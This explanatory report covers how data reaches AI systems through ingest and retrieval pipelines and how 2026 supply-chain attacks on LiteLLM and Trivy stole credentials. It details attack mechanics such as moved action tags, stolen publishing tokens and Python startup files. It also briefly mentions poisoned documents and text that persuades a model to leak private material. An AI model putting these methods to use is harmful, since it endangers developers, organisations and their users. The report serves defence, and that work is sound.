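# Securing the software that feeds data to AI systems

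## How data reaches an AI system and what software handles it

AI systems such as chatbots work on text, much of which starts out as web pages, PDFs, scanned letters or spreadsheets. An ingest pipeline is the sequence of programs that fetches these files, reads and converts them, stores the result and loads it for the model. Those programs depend on software written by other people, including open-source packages, the tools that build them and the operating system. The tool chain is the pipeline together with everything it depends on. Attackers have begun to target these chains. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers put malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that passes requests to AI providers and has about 23 million downloads a week, on a public download site in March 2026 and again in October.

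Documents reach a model in two ways, and the same PDF can be used in both. In training, developers run a huge collection of text through the model to set its internal numbers, and afterward the model works without the documents. In retrieval, often called RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), the model doesn't change. When someone asks a question, a program looks up stored documents and puts passages from them in the model's input.

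### A PDF on its way into training

A crawler is a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, such as a research paper on a university's website. For its language model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI used a crawler named AI2Bot, which followed websites' instructions to crawlers and did not go past paywalls. It downloaded 238 million different PDFs, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Many developers instead start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that keeps only the first part of a large file. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) puts the limit at 5 MiB since March 2025, up from 1 MiB, and finds that truncation still affects PDFs about 49 times as often as web content in general. Software that reads this archive must therefore routinely handle broken files. A crawler needs access only to the open internet and somewhere to write files, but it accepts files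 from anyone who runs a website.

Next, a parser, a program that reads a file format and turns it into structured data, opens the PDF. It finds no paragraphs, because the format began as a way to specify how a page should look on paper. As Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues explain in *olmOCR* (2025), a PDF stores single characters, each with a font and a position. Another program, the extractor, works out which characters form a word and which column comes first. It is built on parsers and produces the text that the model will receive.

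*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes rule-based extraction libraries such as pypdf and Poppler, which read the stored characters directly. Other extractors render the page as an image and recognise the letters in it, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). Products aimed at AI developers, such as LlamaParse, often add further processing to a rule-based library. The institute's own extractor, olmOCR, combines these methods. It uses pypdf to extract blocks of text with their positions and Poppler to turn the page into an image, then gives both to a vision language model, which writes out the page in reading order. To convert millions of documents, many machines with graphics processors each take batches of about 500 pages and can coordinate through a shared folder in cloud storage. An extractor set up this way continually opens files from strangers,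 and it has access to expensive hardware and to storage that other machines also use.

A document's contents can affect which software opens it. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes the pipeline that produced FinePDFs, a public collection of 475 million PDFs from Common Crawl. A small classifier sent files with embedded text to a converter named Docling and image-only files to an OCR model. Whoever makes a PDF can therefore influence which of the two processes it by choosing whether to include embedded text.

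Cleaning comes next, although some of it happens earlier to save money. Olmo 3's developers dropped non-English and spam-heavy files before extraction, and afterwards dropped files that the extractor had failed to read too often, which left 160 million documents. Removing near-duplicates left 156 million. Two smaller language models then checked for private information, one using the first page and the other the first 5,000 characters, which reduced the pool to 148 million. Further rules, including some against documents made up largely of tables or numbers, left 108 million. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which documents a collection of German academic web pages and PDFs, describes a different order. Its pipeline removed byte-identical copies first, cutting 84.9 million captured PDFs to 15.0 million, because OCR on the remainder alone took around 10,000 hours on high-end AI chips. Cleaning tools can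 read the whole collection and delete from it. The filters that *Olmo 3* lists check for poor quality, repetition and private data, but none checks for documents built to attack the pipeline. Most of them also need text that the parser has already produced, so they could not protect the parser.

The last step before training is to package the text. A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the short pieces of words that a model processes, and another program joins or splits documents into passages of a fixed length. The results go into large files in cloud storage. When training starts, a data loader streams those files to the machines that train the model. The loader can read the whole dataset, and it runs inside the training cluster, close to the unfinished model. Some storage formats also let the loader rebuild program objects from a file, a step called deserialization, which can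 run code in certain formats.

### The same PDF in a retrieval system

Suppose an employee uploads the same paper to a company's internal assistant. A tutorial from LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, shows this process with a company's annual report. A package named pdf-parse reads the file. A splitter cuts each page into smaller passages so that the rest of the page doesn't dilute the relevant sentence. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A database called a vector store holds the vectors and their text. When someone asks a question, the application converts it into a vector, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the model's input.

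The files here are fewer and often more sensitive. The application can read whatever employees upload. It may hold one key for the embedding model's provider and another for the vector store, since some stores run on a supplier's servers and require a login. LangChain also recommends a tracing service that records what happens inside the application, so another supplier may receive copies of the data it handles. As Liu and Ming point out, the person who uploaded the paper does not ordinarily see the extracted text, which is what the model receives.

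A bad document in a retrieval system can affect answers within minutes, but only for people who search that collection, and an administrator can delete it. In a training set, the document may sit unused for months until a training run, but it then affects everyone who uses the model. Deleting the file afterwards does not remove that influence.

### Applications, dependencies and the operating system

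The top layer of a tool chain is the application, the program that a team writes or chooses, such as a crawler, an extractor or an assistant. It runs on top of its dependencies, the packages it needs to work, which in turn run on the operating system. Applications often contain little of the code that handles documents. *MMORE* (2025) notes, for example, that LangChain and its competitor LlamaIndex rely on external loaders to parse files.

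A developer who follows Unstructured's *Full installation*, the instructions for a popular document converter, installs software from all of these layers with a few commands. The first command installs the Python library, with optional extras for each file type. The developer then uses the operating system's installer to add libmagic, which detects file types; Poppler and the OCR program Tesseract, for PDFs and images; pandoc, for e-books; and LibreOffice, a full office suite, for Microsoft Office documents. Pinning the Python packages, which means fixing their exact versions, does not fix the version of Poppler or LibreOffice. Unstructured also offers smaller installations with fewer dependencies.

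*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counted 482 packages behind 52 open-source language models, 388 of them from outside Python's standard library. Sixty per cent of the packages appeared only once. The count is based on import statements in the projects' own code, so it omits transitive dependencies (packages that other packages pull in), and the true total must be larger.

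The operating system controls which files and networks each program can reach. By default, a program gets all the rights of the user account that started it. So a PDF parser that needs only one file can usually read everything else in that account, including saved passwords, unless it runs in a sandbox, which limits what it can access.

### Registries, build pipelines and credentials

Most packages come from a package registry, a public site from which an installer downloads them automatically. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files and 130,000 new projects in 2025, or over 10,000 files a day. No one reviews the files before they appear.

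When a developer asks for one package, pip, the standard installer for Python, works out what else that package needs and fetches it all. Unless the developer sets a limit, pip takes the latest version that fits, according to its official manual, PyPA's *pip install*. Two people who run the same command a week apart can therefore end up with different code. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains that a package can run code during installation, when a program imports it, and every time Python starts, always with the user's own permissions. Since version 12, released in July 2026, the installer npm no longer runs the installation scripts of dependencies unless the developer allows them, as GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

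Packages reach the registry through a build pipeline, often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). This automated system fetches a project's source code, tests it, turns it into an installable file and uploads that file. To prove that it acts for the project, it needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives whoever holds it access to a system. Data pipelines also hold many credentials, for cloud storage, databases and AI providers. A thief can copy a credential without removing the original, so its owner may notice nothing until somebody uses the copy. Supply-chain attacks compromise a supplier of software or data in order to reach its users. GitHub, which owns npm and hosts many projects' build pipelines, reports that these attacks often start with a maintainer's account or a project's automated workflows.

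### How flaws get numbers and scores

When someone reports a flaw in published software, a CVE Numbering Authority, such as the vendor or a security organisation, assigns it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to it by the same label. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10, grouped into low, medium, high and critical, based on how easily an attacker can use it and how much damage would follow. Because the score describes the flaw in general, it can mislead about a particular pipeline. For example, a flaw scores lower if a person must open a file to trigger it, but an ingest pipeline opens millions of files automatically.

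The US standards agency NIST used to add its own analysis to the entries in its National Vulnerability Database. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that since April 2026 NIST no longer routinely scores flaws that the numbering authority has already scored, and that it leaves lower-priority entries without scheduled analysis. For many flaws, the only score now comes from the body that issued the number, which may be the vendor.

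Both systems depend on somebody finding the flaw. Liu, Hu and colleagues found that half of the flaws in their sample went undisclosed for more than 56 months. Among the projects that listed their dependencies in a file, 75.8% named at least one version with a published flaw. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, since a project may never call the faulty part of a package. CVE numbers also mainly track mistakes in legitimate software, and a package that somebody has just made malicious has no number yet.

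### Two ways in, three results

An attacker can put malicious code into a tool that the pipeline runs, or feed malicious data to a legitimate tool. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) similarly distinguish adversaries who tamper with packages or model files from those who control web pages, PDFs or training data. The two kinds of attack need different defences. A signature can show that a package came from the right project, but it won't stop a correctly signed parser from opening a malicious PDF.

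| What the attacker achieves | Malicious code in a tool | Malicious data given to a sound tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code | A new version of a package carries code that runs on installation or import | A file exploits a flaw in a parser, or runs code during deserialization |
| Steals secrets | The added code copies keys and tokens and sends them out | A file makes a converter include a private file in its output, or its text persuades a model to reveal private material |
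| Changes what the model learns or reads | An altered extractor rewrites text as it passes through | A document contains false claims, or text that a person looking at the page does not see |

The results overlap, because an attacker who can run code can usually achieve the other two as well. The bottom right cell is somewhat different because the attacker may need only a document that the pipeline accepts, with no software flaw or stolen key. Attackers can also crash software. Denial of service was the most common type of weakness that Liu, Hu and colleagues found, but a crash mostly wastes the operator's time and gives the attacker nothing lasting.

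### Hardening and monitoring

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues note in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) that established security frameworks rest on five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Hardening corresponds to "protect" and means changing a system in advance so that an attack fails or does less damage, for example by pinning versions, removing unneeded packages or running the parser in a sandbox. Monitoring, which covers "detect" and "respond", means watching the system for attacks and acting on them.

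Hardening alone makes a chain secure only if every attack in the table would fail, or do no more damage than the operator has decided to accept, even if nobody noticed it. This must be true of flaws that nobody has found yet, and must remain true as the packages change. A list of known flaws cannot help against an unknown one, but a sandbox can, because it limits what a parser can do regardless of why it misbehaves.

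Monitoring helps only if the attack leaves a trace, a person or program recognises it, and the response comes while the harm is still reversible. The time available depends on what the attacker wanted. A stolen key does no harm until the thief uses it, which may be within minutes. An operator can easily remove a poisoned training document until the training run begins. A false passage in a retrieval system does harm as soon as a reader acts on an answer drawn from it.

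## Why attackers want to compromise AI tools

An attacker who compromises an AI tool usually wants something the tool can reach. This is often a credential, which the attacker can use directly, sell, or use to get into other software.

### Many credentials in one place

LiteLLM is a model gateway, software that passes a company's requests to AI providers and holds the company's keys for them. It connects users to more than 100 language models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). A gateway lets a company switch models without rewriting its software, but an attacker who controls the gateway can copy all of these keys at once.

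The malicious versions of LiteLLM from March took much more than AI keys. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the added code collected database passwords, cloud account keys, SSH keys (used to log in to other servers) and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It also read environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, where developers often keep their OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Most of these secrets had nothing to do with LiteLLM, but the account that ran it had access to them.

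According to Business Standard, CloudSEK, a security firm that studied the attack, describes AI systems as high-value "junctions" between data, identity, computing power and autonomous action. CloudSEK sells protection against such attacks, but the list of stolen secrets supports its point about identity.

Attackers can use some stolen credentials to launch their next attack. If a developer's machine holds a token for publishing on PyPI or npm, the thief can release a malicious version of that developer's package and steal from its users. TeamPCP, the criminal group linked to the March attack, repeated this cycle. It reached LiteLLM through Trivy, which scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM used Trivy in its build pipeline.

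Stolen keys can also stay useful for months. The March versions were on PyPI for only about 40 minutes, but the FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long afterwards. In August the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of them and found they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data belonging to some of the world's biggest organisations leaked online*.

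### Automatic installation

An attacker who compromises a popular package does not have to persuade anyone to install it, because build pipelines install software all day, often in the newest version. Some of the machines that installed LiteLLM in March belonged to people who may never have heard of it, since another package, such as a framework for AI agents, can include it as a transitive dependency.

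In October a malicious version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to Martin's *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). LiteLLM usually gets 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 270,000 every two hours. The malicious version was downloaded less than that probably because most installers requested an older version or already had a copy. The number of victims may be lower still, since one build pipeline may download the same package many times a day.

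In May, after the code of its self-spreading worm Shai-Hulud had appeared online, the group TeamPCP announced a contest with a $1,000 prize for the largest supply-chain attack that used the worm. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the rules scored contestants by the weekly and monthly downloads of the packages they compromised. The scoring did not favor AI packages over other packages with as many downloads. The security firm Dataminr regarded the contest as a way to recruit people and buy the access they had gained.

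### The archive of stolen data

In August 2026 two security firms, Hudson Rock and CloudSEK, published analyses of what the attackers had collected in the campaign. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* presents the analysis by Hudson Rock, which obtained a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files. Many were dumps from CI runners, the machines that run build pipeline jobs, and recorded the settings and secrets present while a job ran. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 dumps to 2,488 company domains. CloudSEK, working from roughly 434,000 files, counted more than 2,500 organisations.

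Linking a file to a company takes some investigation. In one case, the email address of the developer who had changed the code pointed to the radio company SiriusXM, but the server addresses showed that the pipeline belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. CloudSEK rates its confidence in each match. It gives the top rating only if the organisation's own domain appears in the captured data, while a code repository's name supports medium confidence at most.

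A high-confidence match is good evidence that the attackers held secrets from one of the organisation's machines. It does not show that anyone used those secrets, entered the organisation's other systems or took its customers' data. The Hacker News therefore stresses that the total is "not a victim count". CloudSEK and LiteLLM still advise the organisations to replace their keys without waiting for proof of misuse, which is sensible because replacing a key is much less trouble than dealing with a break-in.

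The count could also be too low. Hudson Rock found many files with working passwords but no company name, domain or email address, so their owners may not know that they need to act. The two firms' nearly identical file counts suggest that both studied the same material, so their similar totals provide only limited confirmation. The evidence doesn't support TechRadar's figure of 434,000 compromised pipelines. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the number counts captured files and theft events, and that the firm had not removed duplicates to count separate jobs or pipelines.

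The files may not all have come through LiteLLM. Hudson Rock attributes the data to machines that ran the malicious package, but CloudSEK says the files belong to the wider campaign, which also poisoned Trivy.

### Stolen computing power

AI providers charge for each token of text that a model processes. Many bill at the end of a period and set no spending limit, so that a customer's work doesn't stop unexpectedly. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has responded to a growing number of cases in which criminals exploited this arrangement. It calls the crime token jacking. The thief steals a key that a program uses to log in to an AI provider, sends requests with it and leaves the owner to pay. "Token" in this name means the access key, not a unit of text. LLMjacking is a closely related term for running AI services on stolen cloud accounts.

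Much of the stolen access goes to "transfer stations", which resell access to AI providers to buyers who want a lower price. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. A buyer pays for credits and sends requests to the reseller. The reseller's software chooses a real key from its pool, hides where the request came from and forwards the request to the provider. LiteLLM does much the same job for legitimate companies, except that the reseller's keys may belong to someone else.

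Unit 42 says many buyers are developers looking for cheap access. It adds that rival states could use transfer stations to train their own models at low cost, though it describes no specific case. Buyers also take a risk, because a reseller can secretly send their prompts to a weaker model or search them for secrets.

In some of Unit 42's cases, attackers connected accidentally exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Business Standard, covering the same research, reported millions of dollars, but the lower figure comes from Unit 42's own report. Victims are unlikely to recover the money. A thief who obtains a powerful developer account can also create new keys, remove the spending limit and turn off the usage alerts that might have revealed the theft.

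Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes resellers that collect free credits and startup discounts from cloud providers and sell them on, so not all cheap AI access comes from stolen keys. The size of this market is therefore a poor guide to how much of the access is stolen.

The October attack on LiteLLM offers more direct evidence of demand. The security company Wiz reported that about four and a half hours after the malicious version appeared, the attacker was trying stolen credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz said these tests matched the pattern of LLMjacking. By late October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, so it's unclear whether the attacker went on to use or sell the access.

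Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which researchers leaked cloud keys on purpose. Attackers first probed the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the quickest case. An owner who checks the bill once a month would notice far too late. A spending limit works even when the owner isn't watching, provided that the thief's account can't raise it.

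### Mercor and the AI laboratories' training methods

AI laboratories compete but often buy from the same suppliers. Mercor, a three-year-old startup valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in medicine, law, literature and other fields to help produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

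A data supplier may need to know what kinds of data an AI laboratory selects, how it wants them labelled and what it hopes to teach the model. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) argues that such methods are harder for a competitor to reproduce than a dataset. It also points out that one breach at a shared supplier can expose several rivals at once.

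Mercor says that attackers reached it through the malicious March versions of LiteLLM. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter sent to affected experts in June, states that the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between March 24 and 30, and that the intruder downloaded data. The letter wrongly describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the intruder had access to Mercor's systems for days.

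Lapsus$, an extortion group known for stealing login details, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and contractors. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks the data down into 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents.

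Mercor had not confirmed the authenticity or scale of that material when Biometric Update published *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. A Mercor spokesperson declined to say whether the incident was connected to Lapsus$'s claims, according to TechInformed. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ obtained the data. Researchers at Wiz believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups, which would explain it, but nobody has publicly traced the files from TeamPCP to Lapsus$.

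Customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects are the most valuable part of the alleged haul, and the least certain. Nolan described reports that the breach had exposed this information as unconfirmed. When Mercor (2026) announced the end of its investigation on June 25, it called the impact on customer information "very limited", because many customers do the work on their own platforms. It also said the breach had affected sensitive information about only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts. Mercor has an obvious interest in reporting a small impact, and it did not say how much data was taken.

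Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated, a spokesperson confirmed to The Wall Street Journal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). By then Mercor also faced at least seven class-action lawsuits and disputed their allegations. OpenAI continued its current projects but looked into whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

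Accounts of what Meta did next differ. Mercor said in a June statement that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta said it had ended the relationship. Both could be true if Mercor did not count Meta as a frontier laboratory, but neither source confirms this.

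The breach is weak evidence that attackers set out to steal training methods. The malicious code collected credentials from any machine that installed it, and Mercor called itself one of thousands of affected companies. TeamPCP may have learned only afterwards that one of its victims worked for the leading AI laboratories. But such victims make a large collection of stolen credentials more valuable, because an extortion group can search it for the companies with the most to lose.

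### Who the attackers are

TeamPCP became known in late 2025 and then planted malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group told KrebsOnSecurity that it was a community of skilled individuals with a clear centre but no single operator. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security saw a mixture of motives, including money, disruption, attention and ideology. Eriksen thinks language models have made it much easier to turn published research on an attack into a working campaign, so people with little discipline can now operate on a large scale.

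Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia on August 26, alleging that both were members of the group. ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), a transcript of the press conference, includes an estimate that the group's code potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over half a million credentials. The police put the worldwide cost of repairs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They said such a group could sell its access to other criminals, steal personal data or lock a victim's systems for ransom.

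The group's self-described spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that he had made much less, about $20,000 in total, and had left before the LiteLLM attack. His account is hard to reconcile with the charges. Those against the younger man include dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. No court has ruled on either account. But if the spokesperson's figure is roughly right, some attackers will cause enormous damage for a modest reward, so defenders can't rely on making attacks unprofitable.

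The October attack on LiteLLM came about eight weeks after the arrests. Martin describes the person or group behind it as unidentified.

States are also involved. Amazon attributed a surge in open-source supply-chain attacks to a North Korean group, as Udinmwen reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (2026). Security companies' names for the group include Sapphire Sleet, BlueNoroff and Stardust Chollima. According to Udinmwen, generative AI is helping North Korean hackers disguise malicious code inside trusted software that millions of developers use every week. Here the attackers use AI as a tool, and the software they poison may have nothing to do with AI.

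### Are AI tools special targets?

Criminals may be looking for any popular software that runs near valuable credentials, which now includes AI tools. This is a simpler explanation for the attacks of 2026 than a particular interest in AI systems.

TeamPCP's campaign in March is good evidence for the simpler explanation. It hit Trivy on March 19, LiteLLM on March 24 and Telnyx, a package for telephone and messaging services, on March 27. Of the three, only LiteLLM is an AI tool. The attackers also used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter the code repositories of Checkmarx, a security company. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had also let intruders into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. A security scanner attracts attackers for much the same reason as a model gateway,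 since many build pipelines run it automatically and let it read their secrets.

Attacks on open-source software in general are also rising. Business Standard reports that Kaspersky detected 19,484 malicious packages in 2025, 37 per cent more than the year before. That count covers open-source packages of all kinds, so it doesn't show whether attackers target AI packages disproportionately.

A fair test of whether popularity and access to credentials explain attacks on AI packages would compare them with other packages that have similar download numbers and access to similar credentials. If attackers still targeted the AI packages more often, those two factors would not be enough to explain the difference. The comparison would have to include failed attacks, because counting only successful ones might just show which projects had weaker security.

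Records of how the attackers chose their targets would be better evidence. TeamPCP may have attacked LiteLLM simply because its publishing token was among the secrets that Trivy exposed. If the group held tokens for many equally popular projects and used LiteLLM's first, that would suggest a preference for AI, but if it used whatever tokens it found, the attack was opportunistic. Police seized about 100 terabytes of data from one address in August. If that data includes the group's messages, they might show which explanation is right.

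It would also help to know what thieves do first with the keys they steal. The October attacker looked for AI models, which points to an interest in AI, but the stolen credentials were ordinary AWS keys that an attacker could also have taken through a scanner or a telephone package. The market for stolen computing power therefore makes any widely installed package with access to cloud keys a more attractive target, whether or not it is related to AI.

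## How a malicious package gets into a data pipeline

An attacker can get code into a data pipeline by publishing a package, or a new version of one, that the pipeline's installer downloads automatically. The attacker doesn't need access to the systems of the company that runs the pipeline.

### How an installer chooses versions

Each package on PyPI comes with a list of the other packages it needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. A package manager such as pip or uv collects that list, then those packages' lists, and so on until it has found every package needed. For each one, it looks for the newest version that fits all the ranges. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, it tries older releases until it finds a combination that works.

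The range of package versions a developer allows determines whether a version published this morning can enter the pipeline. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* works through several ranges for LiteLLM, whose malicious versions of March 24, 2026 were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

| What the developer wrote | What it allows | Open to the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| `litellm==1.80.0` | Exactly this version | No |
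| `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | Anything from 1.0 up to, but not including, 1.82 | No |
| `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | Anything from 1.0 up to, but not including, 2.0 | Yes |
| `litellm>=1.80` | 1.80 or anything newer | Yes |
| `litellm` | Any version | Yes |

Attackers can exploit even the cautious-looking range that stops at 2.0. By convention, the first number changes only when a release may break older programs, so developers often accept everything below the next whole number to get fixes automatically. A worm that spread through npm in March raised only the last number of each package's version, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). It also copied each package's original description, so the page looked unchanged.

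Suppose a team builds a contract-sorting pipeline using a framework for AI agents. The team tests the framework and fixes its exact version, but the framework accepts any version of LiteLLM from 1.80 onward (`litellm>=1.80`). A fresh installation at 10:30 UTC on March 24 would have brought in LiteLLM 1.82.6, and the same command at 11:00 would have brought in 1.82.8. Neither the team nor the framework's developers chose 1.82.8, because the team never specified LiteLLM and the developers wrote the range before that version existed.

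FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Most of these (1,388) set a minimum version but no maximum. The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package, so the real number is higher.

### Five ways in

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) on the March attacks. Often the attacker gives the package a lookalike name, such as a popular package's name with two letters swapped, and waits for people to mistype the real one. PyPI now receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day, roughly twice the average for 2025, and relies on outside researchers to scan them.

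An attacker can also register a package name that a coding assistant invented. These assistants are language models that write programs, and they sometimes recommend a nonexistent package because its name resembles real ones. If an assistant gives many users the same wrong name, whoever registers it first controls the package they install. Careful typing doesn't prevent this, and neither does pinning the version, since the developer has the attacker's package from the start.

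A package that people already use is a more valuable target. An attacker can compromise it by stealing a publishing token, a credential that lets a program upload new versions without anyone logging in. PyPI's ordinary tokens last a long time, so the attacker can wait for a good moment to use a stolen one. The attacker then uploads the malicious version directly to the registry without changing the project's source code on GitHub, where another developer might have noticed.

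Taking over a developer's account gives the attacker more control, because it can also give them access to the source code and build pipeline. LiteLLM's October compromise worked this way. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) trace it to a master key that someone committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. Help Net Security reported that the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release pipeline and start a release, a second to approve it, and a third to delete the records. The approval step was meant to prevent anyone from publishing alone, but it relied on each account being controlled by a different person.

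Developers may think less about their build tools. Test programs and security scanners never become part of the finished package, but they may run on the same machine that holds the publishing credentials, so a compromised tool can steal those credentials. In the March attack on LiteLLM, attackers used a tool of this kind to steal a token.

### Trivy

The tool was Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated GitHub workflows and stole a token with wide access, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) identify the fault as a workflow that ran the code in proposed changes with the project's own permissions and secrets, even though anyone can propose a change to an open-source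 project.

Aqua disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials over a few days rather than all at once. According to a company statement in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials as Aqua created them. This explanation is likely but unproven, although Aqua's timeline confirms that some old credentials remained valid.

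The attacker used this access on March 19. Many projects run Trivy through an "action", a ready-made step for build pipelines on GitHub, and specify the version with a tag. A tag is a label on a particular state of the code, and someone with enough access can move it. At about 17:43 UTC the attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's main action to malicious code. Pipelines that had used the same tag for years began to run that code. To hide the change, the attacker copied the author, date and message of each original commit (a recorded change to the code). The malicious part ran first and the real scan followed, so users saw the results they expected.

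The attacker also used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, Trivy 0.69.4. Datadog Security Labs explain that Trivy's ordinary release system then sent this version to several container registries and to the repositories from which Linux machines install software. Aqua contained the attack after about three hours. Three days later, the attacker published two more malicious versions.

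### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's build pipeline installed Trivy with the Linux installer apt without specifying a version, so each run fetched the newest one. When a run fetched version 0.69.4, the malware in it ran inside the pipeline and copied the pipeline's secrets.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe two other mistakes that made the theft possible. First, every pipeline step, from testing to publishing, shared one environment, so the scanner could see the credentials the publishing step used. Second, those credentials were permanent values stored in that environment. A scanner has to read code but doesn't need a PyPI token, so if the publishing step had run separately, the malicious scanner would have found much less to steal.

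The date of the theft is uncertain. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates the scan that leaked the token to March 24, the day of the malicious releases. But Aqua says version 0.69.4 was available only from about 18:22 to 21:42 UTC on March 19. Unless LiteLLM's pipeline got an old copy, the scan must have happened on the 19th, and the attackers then held the token for almost five days. In that case LiteLLM would have had time to replace the token, because Aqua published guidance for Trivy's users on March 20. Snyk also says the pipeline ran on GitHub Actions, but Dholakia and Jaff say it ran on CircleCI, and LiteLLM is the better source on its own pipeline.

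At 10:39 UTC on March 24 the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later.

### Code that runs on import and code that runs at startup

Both versions contained code that collected credentials and sent them to the attackers, encrypted so that only they could read them. The code also installed a background service that checked the attackers' server for further programs to run, and this service remained after LiteLLM was uninstalled. If the code found a suitable Kubernetes credential, it tried to put a copy of the service on every machine in the cluster.

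The versions differed in what triggered this code. When a Python program imports part of a package, the code in that part runs. In 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in the file for LiteLLM's gateway. Running the gateway loaded that file, but using LiteLLM only as a library for sending requests did not. FutureSearch concludes that developers who used only the library were safe with this version.

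Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file. Python looks for such files whenever it starts and runs certain lines in them, so any Python program in the same environment set off the malware, even one that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. In an ingest pipeline, the crawler, the extractor and the data loader may all be Python programs that share one set of packages. A nightly job that converts PDFs in that environment would have triggered the malware. The October attackers also used startup files.

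Python reads these files when it starts, so an installer that is already running would not normally execute one it has just written. PyPI and FutureSearch both say that the malware ran during installation, but normally another Python program would have to start first, which usually happens within seconds on a build machine. FutureSearch's count of 23,142 environments in which the malware ran is probably too high, because it includes every download of 1.82.8 by pip, and a download doesn't always lead to an installation.

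### Who was spared

People were safe if they already had an older version and did not upgrade that day, or if they used a lock file created before the attack and not updated during it. A lock file lists the exact version of every package a project uses, including transitive dependencies, and protects only the project that uses it. If a developer publishes a library that accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, the library's users get the newest one regardless of the developer's own lock file.

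LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attack did not affect the company's hosted service. Users of its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs, were also unaffected because the image was built from a list of exact package versions. Anyone who installed LiteLLM from its source code on GitHub was safe too, since the attackers had changed only the files on PyPI.

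Some of these choices would not have helped in October, when the attacker controlled the release pipeline that produced both the PyPI package and the Docker images. Images with general tags such as "latest" contained the malware for about two and a half hours, longer than the package stayed on PyPI. Customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

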